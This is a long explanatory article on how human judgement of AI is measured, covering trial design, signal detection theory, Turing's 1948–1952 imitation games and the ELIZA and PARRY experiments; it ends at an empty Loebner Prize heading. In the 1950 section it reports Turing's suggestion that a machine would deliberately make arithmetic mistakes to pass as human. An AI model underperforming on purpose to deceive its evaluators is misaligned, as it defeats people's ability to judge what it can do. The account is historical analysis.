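# Measuring how people judge, trust and use AI, from the Turing test to 2026

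## What changes when a person is part of the test

Researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two broad ways. In the more common one, no person takes part. A developer gives the system a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and a program compares the answers with a key. The score is the share the system got right. It measures system-alone performance, meaning how well the system does a task by itself.

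In the other kind of test, the result depends on what a person judges or does. The person may decide whether a hidden conversation partner is human, rate an answer, decide whether to follow advice, or try to complete a task with the system's help. The best-known example is the Turing test, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation alone.

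Testing an AI system alone and testing it with a person can give very different results. In February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that large language models (LLMs, systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply) named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, while members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The lower figure measures joint performance, or how well a person and an AI system do a task together. It depends on both the models and the people, and their contributions can't be separated using that figure alone.

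A person can take part in a test without changing it very much. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, call an evaluation static if it looks at fixed inputs and outputs in isolation, whether a human or a program does the scoring. Someone who grades single answers from a list is therefore still taking part in a static test. An interactive evaluation follows an exchange over several turns, in which the user and the system respond to each other, so two participants will rarely give the system the same input. Anyone can rerun a benchmark on next year's model and compare the scores, but repeating a test with people means recruiting participants again, who will either be different people or have already taken the test.

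### What these tests record

Tests with people record judgements, attitudes, behaviours and outcomes.

A judgement is a decision about what something is. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants marked each teammate as AI, human or "not sure". An attitude is what a person reports thinking or feeling, and the same participants also rated their teammates for trust. A behaviour is what a person does with the system's output. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who chooses to donate money when the AI recommends it. An outcome is how the task turned out, such as whether the user completed it or got the right answer.

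A user may report high trust in a system and ignore its advice, or follow the advice and get the wrong answer. Researchers therefore usually distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, and the two have to be measured separately.

### The vocabulary of a trial

Most of the methods come from medicine and psychology, and one small study can introduce nearly all the terms. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a 30-minute lesson helps people tell real photographs from AI-generated images. Thirty-two US government intelligence analysts each judged 40 images, took the lesson, and then judged 40 different images.

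Random assignment means using chance to decide who gets which condition. Kamali and colleagues split their images into sets A and B, then randomly assigned analysts to see either A before the lesson and B after it, or the reverse. Without random assignment, the groups may differ from the start. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of early adopters of AI, who tend to be more skilled or motivated than people who hold back, so simply comparing users with non-users makes the AI look better than it is.

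A control group goes through the same study without the thing being tested. In a trial of AI access, the control group typically does the task with no AI, or with whatever tools they would otherwise use. The analysts had no separate control group, but those who saw set A before the lesson were compared with those who saw it afterwards.

Preregistration means that researchers put on record, before collecting data, what they will measure and how they will analyse it. They can still change the plan, but the change is visible, so they cannot quietly pick whichever analysis came out best. Kamali and colleagues planned to use 100 images, with 50 in each session. After technical problems, they used 97, with 40 in each session, and reported both changes.

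A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how far chance in sampling might have moved it. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. Kamali and colleagues estimated that their lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 15.4. The interval is wide, as expected with 32 people.

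The chance level is the score that guessing would earn. It is 50% for a yes-or-no question when half the correct answers are yes, and 20% for a choice among five options. An uneven mix of items can raise it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied authorship judgements using 300 German chat messages, 239 of which came from an AI. A judge who called every message AI would have been right about 80% of the time.

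### Internal, external and construct validity

A trial can have all of these features and still not support its authors' claim. *Principles and Guidelines* adopts Shadish, Cook and Campbell's 2002 scheme, which groups the ways this can happen by type of validity.

Internal validity is the extent to which a study shows that the thing the researchers varied caused the difference they saw. Random assignment is the main protection, but the analysis can still go wrong, as appears to have happened with the 9 points that Kamali and colleagues report. Their regression subtracts the improvement of the analysts who finished on set B from the improvement of those who finished on set A. Both groups had the lesson, so its average effect cancels out, leaving mostly the difference in difficulty between the two sets of images, counted twice.

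The published coefficients allow the comparison that the design was meant to provide. On set A, untrained analysts were right 72% of the time and trained analysts 78%. On set B the figures were 68% and 73%. So the lesson seems to have been worth 5 or 6 points. (The confidence interval is no help here. It allows for bad luck in sampling, and has nothing to say about whether the researchers estimated the right quantity.)

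External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and systems. A finding about analysts who had unlimited time to zoom in on still images may not hold for someone scrolling through a phone, or for images from a newer generator.

Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is said to measure. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of a study that claims to measure writing quality but in practice counts words or scores grammar. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly criticize tests of harm that examine only the model. Finding manipulative language in a model's reply does not establish that the reply changed anyone's decision, so a test that counts such replies measures the model's output, not its effect on people. They accept cheaper tests, in which a program looks for a pattern in the text, once experiments with people have linked that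 pattern to an effect on readers.

Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another. A flawless randomised trial with a badly chosen measure gives "a credible answer to the wrong question", in the words of *Principles and Guidelines*. AI trials also have their own threats to validity, such as a company updating the model during the study.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose that judges talk to hidden partners, half of them machines, and label each one "machine" or "human". The hit rate, H, is the share of machines labelled "machine", and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of humans labelled "machine". Neither rate measures skill by itself, since a judge who calls everybody a machine has a perfect hit rate.

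Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates a judge's skill from the judge's leaning towards one answer. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) explains the idea with memory for faces, and the same reasoning applies directly to telling machines from humans. Each conversation partner leaves the judge with some impression of how machine-like it was. Machines score higher on average, but the impressions vary, so some humans seem more machine-like than some machines. The impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for humans and one for machines. The judge picks a cut-off and answers "machine" whenever an impression exceeds it.

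Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the cut-off to the point midway between those centres. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas follow from placing the centre of the human curve at 0, the centre of the machine curve at d′ and the cut-off at k. The share of the human curve above k is F, so z(F) = −k. The share of the machine curve above k is H, so z(H) = d′ − k. Therefore z(H) − z(F) = d′, and −[z(H) + z(F)]/2 = k − d′/2, which is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between the two centres.

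A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell the two kinds apart. A c of 0 means the judge favours neither answer, a negative c means a leaning towards "machine", and a positive c means a leaning towards "human". Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses these meanings, so the formula is worth checking before comparing studies.

Take two panels of judges:

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c | Partners called "machine" | Answers correct |
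|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.99 | 0.00 | 50% | 84% |
| Second panel | 0.93 | 0.31 | 1.48 | −0.50 | 1.97 | −0.49 | 62% | 81% |

The two panels are equally good at telling machines from humans, but the second is more inclined to say "machine", so only 7% of the machines pass as human with it, compared with 16% with the first. From those figures alone, a reader might conclude that the second panel faced worse machines. The share of correct answers is also misleading, though less so here. Wixted gives a more extreme example, in which one person gets 84% right and another 74%, although both have a d′ of 2.

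In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), human observers correctly identified 84.7% of the AI portraits and 85.7% of the real photographs. Claude Opus 4.8 identified 96.2% of the AI portraits but only 31.8% of the real photographs, because it answered "AI" to most images of both kinds. These rates give a d′ of about 2.1 for the people and 1.3 for the model. The model's criterion is about −1.1, which reflects its bias towards answering "AI".

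As Stanislaw and Todorov point out, d′ is independent of the judge's leaning only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Confidence ratings can be used to check this, but a single pair of H and F is not enough. Perfect scores are also a problem, because z(1) is infinite. Claude Fable 5, a newer model in the portrait study, caught every AI image, so its d′ has no finite value without a correction, even though it also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI. *Socially fluent AI* uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of machines, and does likewise for false alarms. It also computes d′ for each participant separately, because a group that scores near chance overall may contain a few people who are good at the task.

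Another way to deal with leanings is to show the judge a human and a machine side by side and ask which is the machine. A general readiness to say "machine" then no longer matters. Under the theory's assumptions, judges with a d′ of 2 would be right about 92% of the time, against the 84% and 81% in the table, only because the format of the question has changed. Judges can still lean towards one position over the other, and *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, measures its criterion in that sense.

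### Did the system change, or did the people?

When a result of this kind changes, the system may have changed or the people may have. Suppose judges catch fewer machines one year than judges did the year before. The machines may have become more convincing. The judges may also be less skilled, or equally skilled but more reluctant to say "machine".

The change among the intelligence analysts can be attributed to the people, because trained and untrained analysts judged the same pool of images. Kamali and colleagues found that d′ rose by 0.36 after the lesson, while the criterion moved 0.12 towards "AI", a shift that was not statistically significant. These figures average over both orders of the image sets, so they avoid the problem with the 9 points. They also cast doubt on another of the study's conclusions, that the analysts improved mainly at judging real photographs. The analysts mostly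 got better at catching fakes, since the hit rate, calculated set by set from the published coefficients, rose from about 0.78 to 0.86, while the false-alarm rate fell only from 0.36 to 0.33.

Who takes part can affect the results even when no one is given a lesson. In the portrait study, people's criterion stayed close to 0 from their twenties to their sixties, but their sensitivity fell with age. The same portraits will therefore seem easier to detect in a study of students than in a study of people near retirement. This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out.

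Instructions can also affect judgments, as Laubrock's experiments with language models as judges show. When the prompt stated what share of the texts came from an AI, the models' answers shifted with the stated share. Models further trained to be assistants mostly shifted by more than the change in the odds warranted, and models without that training by less.

In principle, researchers can separate the effects of the system from those of the people by holding one of them constant. To compare systems, they draw judges or users from one pool, give them the same instructions and randomly assign each person to a system. If they want to learn about people, they keep the system or the images fixed and vary the training, the instructions or who takes part. Comparisons across years are harder because developers replace their models and potential participants have spent another year using AI.

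## Turing's imitation game and the role he gave the interrogator, 1948 to 1952

Alan Turing described three tests, in 1948, 1950 and 1952, in which a person tries to work out whether a hidden player is a machine. They differ in who judges, what the judge may ask and what counts as success.

### A game of chess, 1948

The earliest test appears in "Intelligent Machinery", a report that Turing wrote for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Programmable computers were scarce in 1948, so he used a "paper machine", meaning a person with pencil and paper who follows written rules. In the experiment, A and C are rather poor chess players, and B acts as the paper machine. C plays against an opponent in another room, either A or the paper machine, and tries to tell which it is. Turing thought that C might find this quite difficult. He wrote that he had done an experiment of this kind, but the report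 does not give the number of games or correct guesses.

Turing described the chess experiment under the heading "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's own properties. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we are little tempted to see intelligence in it. Two people could therefore disagree about the same object because one of them had found out its rules. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, stresses that Turing introduced the chess game as an experiment "on these lines", so it tested how C responds to the machine.

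C faces only one opponent at a time, so the result also depends on C's criterion, or readiness to answer "machine".

### Man, woman and machine, 1950

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing argued that answering it from the ordinary meanings of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he thought absurd, so he replaced the question with one about a game.

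Turing first describes the game with three human players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to decide which is which. The interrogator types questions and reads typed answers. The man tries to make the interrogator decide wrongly, so if asked about his hair, he might say it is shingled, with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. She can say that she is the woman, but the man can write the same thing.

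Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman.

The criterion compares two error rates and has no fixed pass mark. The machine has to fool interrogators as often as men do, whether that is in 30% of games or only 10%. An interrogator who guessed would be wrong half the time, so a machine could meet the criterion even if interrogators usually identified it.

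The man–woman game works much like the control group in a trial. A careless interrogator will make more mistakes in both games, which raises both the machine's score and the score it has to match. This corrects only imperfectly for the interrogator's skill, because the two games call for different knowledge. An interrogator may be very good at catching a man who is bluffing about hairstyles but not know what to ask a computer.

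It is also unclear whom the machine should imitate. If it simply takes over the man's part, it should pretend to be a woman. But later in the paper Turing has a man play B, originally the woman's part, which suggests that the machine only has to pass as human. Scholars still disagree about this. Most later tests have compared a machine with a human and dropped the man–woman game, so they lack Turing's baseline of how often interrogators wrongly identified the man and the woman.

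Typed messages keep looks and voices out of the interrogator's decision. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for being unable to "shine in beauty competitions". The interrogator can ask about almost any subject but cannot demand a practical demonstration.

One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer, given after about 30 seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake there, but he later considers the objection that an interrogator could identify a machine by its accuracy at arithmetic. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. The game therefore rewards human-like answers even when they are worse.

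Turing accepted that the game could be unfair to machines. A man who tried to pass as a computer would fail at once because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still fail to pass as a man. Turing called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. A pass would therefore count in the machine's favour, though a failure would not show that it can't think.

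### The 70% prediction

In the 1950 paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

The five minutes and the 70% belong to a prediction that is separate from Turing's criterion for passing, as *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out. The criterion is still the comparison with the man–woman game. If men fooled interrogators in 40% of those games, a machine that fooled them in 30% would fulfil the prediction but fail the test. Readers have often taken the prediction for the pass mark, and contest organisers later adopted a threshold of 30% wrong decisions.

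An interrogator who is right 70% of the time does well above the 50% expected by chance. For a choice between two players side by side, signal detection theory gives a sensitivity of d′ = √2 × z(0.70), or about 0.74. So Turing was forecasting machines that people could still tell from humans, though not very reliably.

### A jury, 1952

In January 1952 the BBC broadcast a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The script, Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), replaces the single interrogator with a jury. The jurors question a player they cannot see, and the machine passes if a "considerable proportion" of them mistake it for a human, though Turing gave no figure.

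Each jury makes a number of judgements, and sometimes the hidden player is a man. Turing explained that this would stop jurors from answering "machine" every time without proper thought. A jury can still lean toward one answer, but that bias matters less in the 1950 game, where the interrogator compares two players side by side.

Turing barred experts on machines from the jury. He may have done so because, as he remarked in 1948, a person who has worked out a machine's rules no longer sees intelligence in it. A more practical reason is that an expert would know which questions machines handle badly. Either way, the machine's chances depend on whom the organisers allow to judge.

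Proudfoot's IEEE Spectrum article *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* recounts that the jurors could otherwise ask anything they liked, and the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human. Turing said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred. This need not contradict his 1950 prediction of fifty years, which was for a machine that could fool people in 30% of five-minute games.

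| | 1948 | 1950 | 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | A rather poor chess player | An interrogator ("average", in the prediction) | A jury without experts on machines |
| Hidden players at a time | One | Two | One |
| Subject | Chess | Almost anything | Anything |
| What counts as success | Not stated | Interrogators err as often as in the man–woman game | The machine takes in a considerable proportion of the jury |

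### What would a pass show?

Turing never fully explained why fooling a judge should have anything to do with thinking. *The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, compares three explanations that commentators have offered: the game defines thinking, it provides evidence of thinking, or thinking depends partly on how observers respond.

The view that Turing was defining thinking goes back to the early 1950s. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, states the definition as a disposition to give sensible verbal responses to any sequence of verbal inputs. In a text included in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, Block writes that the definition is appealing because it covers people, machines and anything else that might be intelligent. Turing's words give some support to this reading of him. He called the game a "criterion for 'thinking'", and when Newman remarked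 in 1952 that judges may not "go behind the scenes and criticise the method", Turing did not object.

In the same broadcast, however, Turing said that he didn't want to define thinking and saw no need to agree on a definition. A definition would also have to cover everything that thinks, and he had already accepted that a thinking machine might fail the test. Proudfoot adds that the design of the game makes little sense on this reading. A machine can pass because the interrogator is gullible or the programmer is lucky, so a researcher who cared only about the machine's behaviour would do better to set it tasks and leave out the interrogator.

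The philosopher James Moor argued in 1976 that a pass would be good evidence of thinking, but no more than that. We believe that other people think because it is part of our best explanation of what they do, and we could come to believe it of a machine in the same way. Turing's reply to Jefferson fits this view. Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks, and that people normally avoid the problem through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then compared the game, with player B left out, to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Good answers in such an examination are evidence of understanding,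 but they do not define it. In Turing's example, the examiner asks a sonnet-writer why the first line compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day.

Proudfoot rejects Moor's reading because Turing did not challenge Newman's rule and showed no interest in using the game to discover a machine's inner processes. This isn't decisive, because Newman's rule concerns how judges should score the game, and people who follow it can still disagree about what a good score is evidence of.

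She herself proposes that the interrogator's response is part of what intelligence is. She compares intelligence with colour. On one theory, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. Likewise, a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in an imitation game played in the real world with no restriction on subject. Unlike the other readings, this one gives a meaning to "emotional concept" and explains why Turing scored the interrogator's mistakes and kept experts off the jury.

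The weak point of Proudfoot's proposal is the 1948 sentence it rests on, because Turing was writing about when we *regard* something as intelligent, and people can be wrong about that. Some scholars take the word "emotional" as a warning against prejudice. Proudfoot needs "regard" to mean "rightly regard". Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, considers that reading reasonable but thinks intelligence is better compared to water than to colour. People first identified water by how it looks, feels and tastes, but what makes something water is that it is H₂O. Interrogators' responses might likewise point to some underlying nature of intelligence, and a later discovery about that nature could show that those responses were wrong.

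Turing's texts do not settle which reading is right, although the 1952 broadcast makes it hard to defend reading the game as a definition. The choice of reading affects what a researcher should do about gullible interrogators. If the game provides evidence, their mistakes weaken that evidence, and sharper interrogators would improve the test. On Proudfoot's reading, average people's responses set the standard, so unusually sharp interrogators would be applying a different one.

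### Four objections

Block objects to the definition. Suppose programmers could give a machine a list of every possible hour-long conversation in which one party gives sensible replies. When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. It would pass the test without working anything out. Block concludes that intelligence depends on the internal processing that produces behaviour, a view he calls psychologism.

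Nobody could build this machine. Even if the interrogator had only 10,000 possible remarks to choose from at each of 20 turns, the list would have to contain 10⁸⁰ conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block concedes that the machine is only logically possible, and Proudfoot restricts her criterion to the real world to exclude it. She also cites Newman's 1952 comment that a program that analysed every possible chess game would run for thousands of millions of years.

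Whether this answers Block depends on whether the test is meant to define intelligence or provide evidence of it. An imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition, which must hold in every conceivable case, but evidence only has to be reliable for machines that somebody might build. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, instead argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes. If that is right, someone who judges intelligence by behaviour alone can also deny that the machine has any.

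A limit on size does not answer the Chinese room argument. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook for matching symbols. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running the same program would understand no more than the person does, and the rulebook could contain any program. Harnad's *Minds, Machines and Searle* lists the idea that the Turing test is decisive as one of three beliefs Searle was attacking.

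The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person is only one part of a system, and the system as a whole may understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and so become the whole system, still without understanding a word of Chinese. Defenders of the test can also repeat Turing's reply to Jefferson, that we have only behaviour to judge other people by too. Searle's argument is stronger against the claim that a pass would prove understanding than against the claim that a pass is evidence of it, because evidence can mislead in some cases and still be useful.

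The philosopher Keith Gunderson argued in 1964 that the test is too easy. He imagined a game in which the interrogator puts a foot through a hole in a wall, someone on the other side steps on it, and the interrogator has to say whether that person is a man or a woman. If a box that drops rocks on the foot replaced the man, the interrogator might make just as many mistakes. No one would conclude that the box has human abilities. Gunderson thought that success at the imitation game was likewise a single accomplishment, while thinking involves many.

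Stepping on toes takes only one ability, however, while Turing's interrogator can move from poetry to arithmetic to chess and follow up any suspicious answer. This is a good reply to Gunderson if interrogators use that freedom. If they spend five minutes on small talk, the machine only has to be good at small talk, and his objection applies to that test even if it fails against the one Turing described.

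Robert French, a cognitive scientist, objected that the test is too hard. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he agreed with Turing that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but argued that the test detects only human intelligence, much as a test of flight modelled on seagulls would fail an aeroplane. French's interrogator first asks a sample of people some odd questions, such as how good a name "Flugly" would be for a teddy bear or for a glamorous film star. People give broadly similar ratings because they share a lifetime of associations that they have never had to think about. The interrogator then puts the same questions to both hidden players and picks as human the one whose ratings are closer to the sample's. French argued that a machine would fail unless it had experienced the world as people do. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he went further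 and said that only a physical, social and behavioural copy of a human being could pass.

In 2001, a program posed an early challenge to this by estimating such associations from how often words occurred together in 350 million web pages. French replied that it failed on even simple questions, and that a clever interrogator would have caught it anyway. Large language models have since passed three-party versions of the game without having lived a human life, so French was wrong about what it takes to fool ordinary interrogators. The interrogator he described is harder to fool than the average one Turing asked for, because he has survey data and knows where a machine is likely to fail.

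## ELIZA, PARRY and the Turing test contests, 1966 to 2014

The first programs that people mistook for humans could not have answered most questions, including French's questions about teddy bears. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s, mostly rearranged the user's words and typed them back. Over the next half-century, scripted programs fooled enough judges that newspapers reported a breakthrough in 1991 and a university announced in 2014 that a program had passed the Turing test. The judges did mistake programs for people, but it is harder to say how much the programs contributed to those mistakes.

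### How ELIZA produced its replies

ELIZA followed a script, a list of keywords with rules attached to each. The best-known script, DOCTOR, made it answer roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns patients' statements back to them. Weizenbaum explained how the program worked in *ELIZA* (1966).

The program read a message from left to right and looked up each word in its keyword dictionary. If it found several keywords, it used the one with the highest rank in its script. For example, in "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranked "I". Weizenbaum reasoned that people who talk about everybody usually have a particular person in mind, so ELIZA asked who that was.

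Each keyword came with decomposition rules, which are patterns for cutting a sentence into numbered parts. For example, the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME) matches any sentence that contains "you" and ends in "me", with each 0 standing for any number of words. It cuts "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A reassembly rule then builds the reply. The rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) inserts the third part, so ELIZA types "What makes you think I hate you". If the user had written "admire" or a nonsense word instead of "hate", the program would have copied that.

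Most patterns had several reassembly rules, and ELIZA went through them in turn to avoid repeating itself. If a message contained no keyword, it typed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had said earlier in a sentence containing "my". The second method produced an impressive line in Weizenbaum's sample conversation. The user types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that the user's boyfriend made them come here. ELIZA had found no keyword in "Bullies", so it used the stored remark about the boyfriend without connecting the two.

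### What the users supplied

Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can appear ignorant of a subject without seeming odd. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose. ELIZA knew nothing about boats, but users made the same assumption and credited the program with background knowledge, insight and reasoning. Weizenbaum called these assumptions the speaker's own contribution to the conversation.

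In his best-known observation, Weizenbaum (1967) recalled in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time, asked one day to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. She knew that she was talking to a machine, but his 1966 paper mentioned some users who were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human.

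Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for people's tendency to credit a simple program with understanding it does not have. People can do this without mistaking the program for a person, as the secretary's request suggests. A Turing test records only whether they make that mistake, so it can miss much of the effect.

The evidence from the 1960s consists of anecdotes, and the users had agreed to play along. Weizenbaum told them to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of the role. When they did step out, the replies quickly got worse. He thought users would give up the illusion once they had to make too many excuses for ELIZA. In 1966 he asked what experimental design would turn these encounters into a rigorous test, but he did not run such a test.

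*Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide about Weizenbaum's 1976 book, lists three reactions to ELIZA that shocked him. People wanted private conversations with it, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed it had solved the problem of understanding language. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life...* recounts that these reactions turned his attention to the relationship between individuals and computers.

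### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University who had proposed using conversational programs in therapy, ran experiments with PARRY, his program that simulated a paranoid patient. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how it worked. PARRY classed each message as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a variable called anger, a threat raised one called fear, and mistrust rose with both. The program then picked a ready-made reply to suit the levels of these variables, such as "Do you know what you are doing?" when anger was high. A strong version simulated a patient with delusions about the Mafia, and a weak version simulated one who was only suspicious.

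In the first experiment, reported in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes*, Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) asked eight psychiatrists to conduct two interviews each by teletype, one with a paranoid patient from a locked hospital ward and one with PARRY. Half of the psychiatrists interviewed PARRY first. The researchers told them that the teletype was meant to remove tone of voice and gesture, and did not mention that a patient might be a program. After every reply, the psychiatrists rated from 0 to 9 how paranoid the reply was and how paranoid the patient seemed overall.

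The researchers then sent transcripts to 105 psychiatrists picked at random from a professional directory, and 33 returned usable ratings. Each psychiatrist received an interview with PARRY, one with a paranoid patient and one with a patient who was not paranoid. The third was a control to check whether an interview by teletype would look paranoid whoever was being interviewed, and nearly all of its ratings were 0.

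Altogether the two groups of psychiatrists made 41 comparisons. PARRY came out as more paranoid than the patient in 15 and less paranoid in 20, and 6 were ties. Colby and colleagues considered this a successful imitation, since 15 out of 35 is not far from half. But the total mixes the two versions of the program. Leaving out ties, judges rated the strong version above the patient 11 times and below 2 times. They rated the weak version above the patient 4 times and below 18 times. One version was therefore too paranoid and the other not paranoid enough, and the two errors largely cancelled out. (Colby and colleagues welcomed the split for another reason. It meant that the program's settings changed its apparent paranoia in the intended direction.)

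The conditions were also slightly unequal, because a team member corrected the interviewers' spelling for PARRY but not for the patients. Only four patients took part, one of them four times.

Nobody had yet asked the judges to spot a machine. Colby and Hilf sent 100 psychiatrists a pair of transcripts from the same set of interviews, told them that one came from a program, and asked them which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) chose correctly. To see whether people who understood computers would do better, they repeated the test with 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) chose correctly. Later accounts often give that 48% as the psychiatrists' score.

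Both results are close to chance but imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the psychiatrists runs from 36% to 67%, and its upper end is close to the 70% in Turing's prediction. The calculation treats the answers as independent, but they were all about the same eight pairs of interviews, so a few unusual interviews could have affected many answers.

More importantly, the judges could not ask their own questions. They only read what interviewers had asked. Colby and colleagues had deliberately not told the interviewers about the program, because people who know about it start trying to catch it and stop asking about paranoia. That makes sense in a study of paranoia, but the interrogator in Turing's test is supposed to try to identify the machine. Colby and Hilf wrote that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing could conduct the interviews.

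The following year, Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, tested a version of PARRY that picked its replies at random, whatever the interviewer typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and 200 others received the transcripts, again paired with interviews of patients. Of the 69 who replied, 34 identified the program. That is about half, as guessing would produce, and it reflected worse on the test than on the program.

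| Version of PARRY | Judges of the transcripts | Replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Psychiatrists | 41 of 100 | 21 (51%) |
| Ordinary | Computer scientists | 67 of 100 | 32 (48%) |
| Random replies | Psychiatrists | 69 of 200 | 34 (49%) |

Colby and Hilf concluded that a programmer learns very little from asking judges which patient is the machine, and that judges should rate separate qualities instead. When they sent transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists to rate in this way, the ratings of PARRY and the patients differed on 7 of 12 qualities. For example, PARRY seemed angrier, more suspicious, less delusional and worse at understanding language.

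The ratings also give some idea of what PARRY's rules contributed. For disordered thinking, PARRY scored about 1.5 points higher than the patients it was compared with, while the random version, which ignored every question, scored about 3 points higher than its own comparison patients. For understanding language, however, PARRY and the random version showed no statistically significant difference.

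### Weizenbaum's typewriter

Paranoid patients may change the subject, answer a question with a question or take offence at a harmless remark. A program that fails to interpret a question may respond in the same ways, and judges who expect a patient will look for a human explanation for its replies. Three clinicians who tried early versions of PARRY diagnosed brain damage. Colby and colleagues traced the diagnosis to irrelevant replies, which the program gave because it could not interpret what the clinicians typed.

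Weizenbaum made the objection in a satirical letter of 1974, which Shieber quotes in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). He announced a model of infantile autism that responds as a patient would, "that is, not at all", and runs on an ordinary typewriter with no computer attached. His argument doesn't depend on the joke's crude picture of autism. If a program imitates a condition in which people fail to respond sensibly, it may match their behaviour perfectly without having any ability or explaining anything about the condition.

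Later that year Colby replied to objections of this kind in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (1974), without mentioning Weizenbaum. He agreed, as a truism, that similar behaviour does not prove similar mechanisms. He wrote that PARRY did reasonably well at being paranoid and at being a patient, but failed at being a person because it had too little knowledge. Some critics attributed PARRY's performance entirely to its ready-made replies. Colby answered that picking from the same replies at random had produced worse ratings for disordered thinking. He also accepted that PARRY needed stronger tests. A newer version scored 5.48 on a nine-point scale of language comprehension, up from 5.25, while patients scored 7.42.

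Colby's answer about random replies is good evidence that PARRY's rules had an effect. It does not support the claim that made PARRY famous, that experts could not tell it from a patient, because they could not tell the random version from a patient either, as one would expect from Weizenbaum's objection.

### The Loebner Prize

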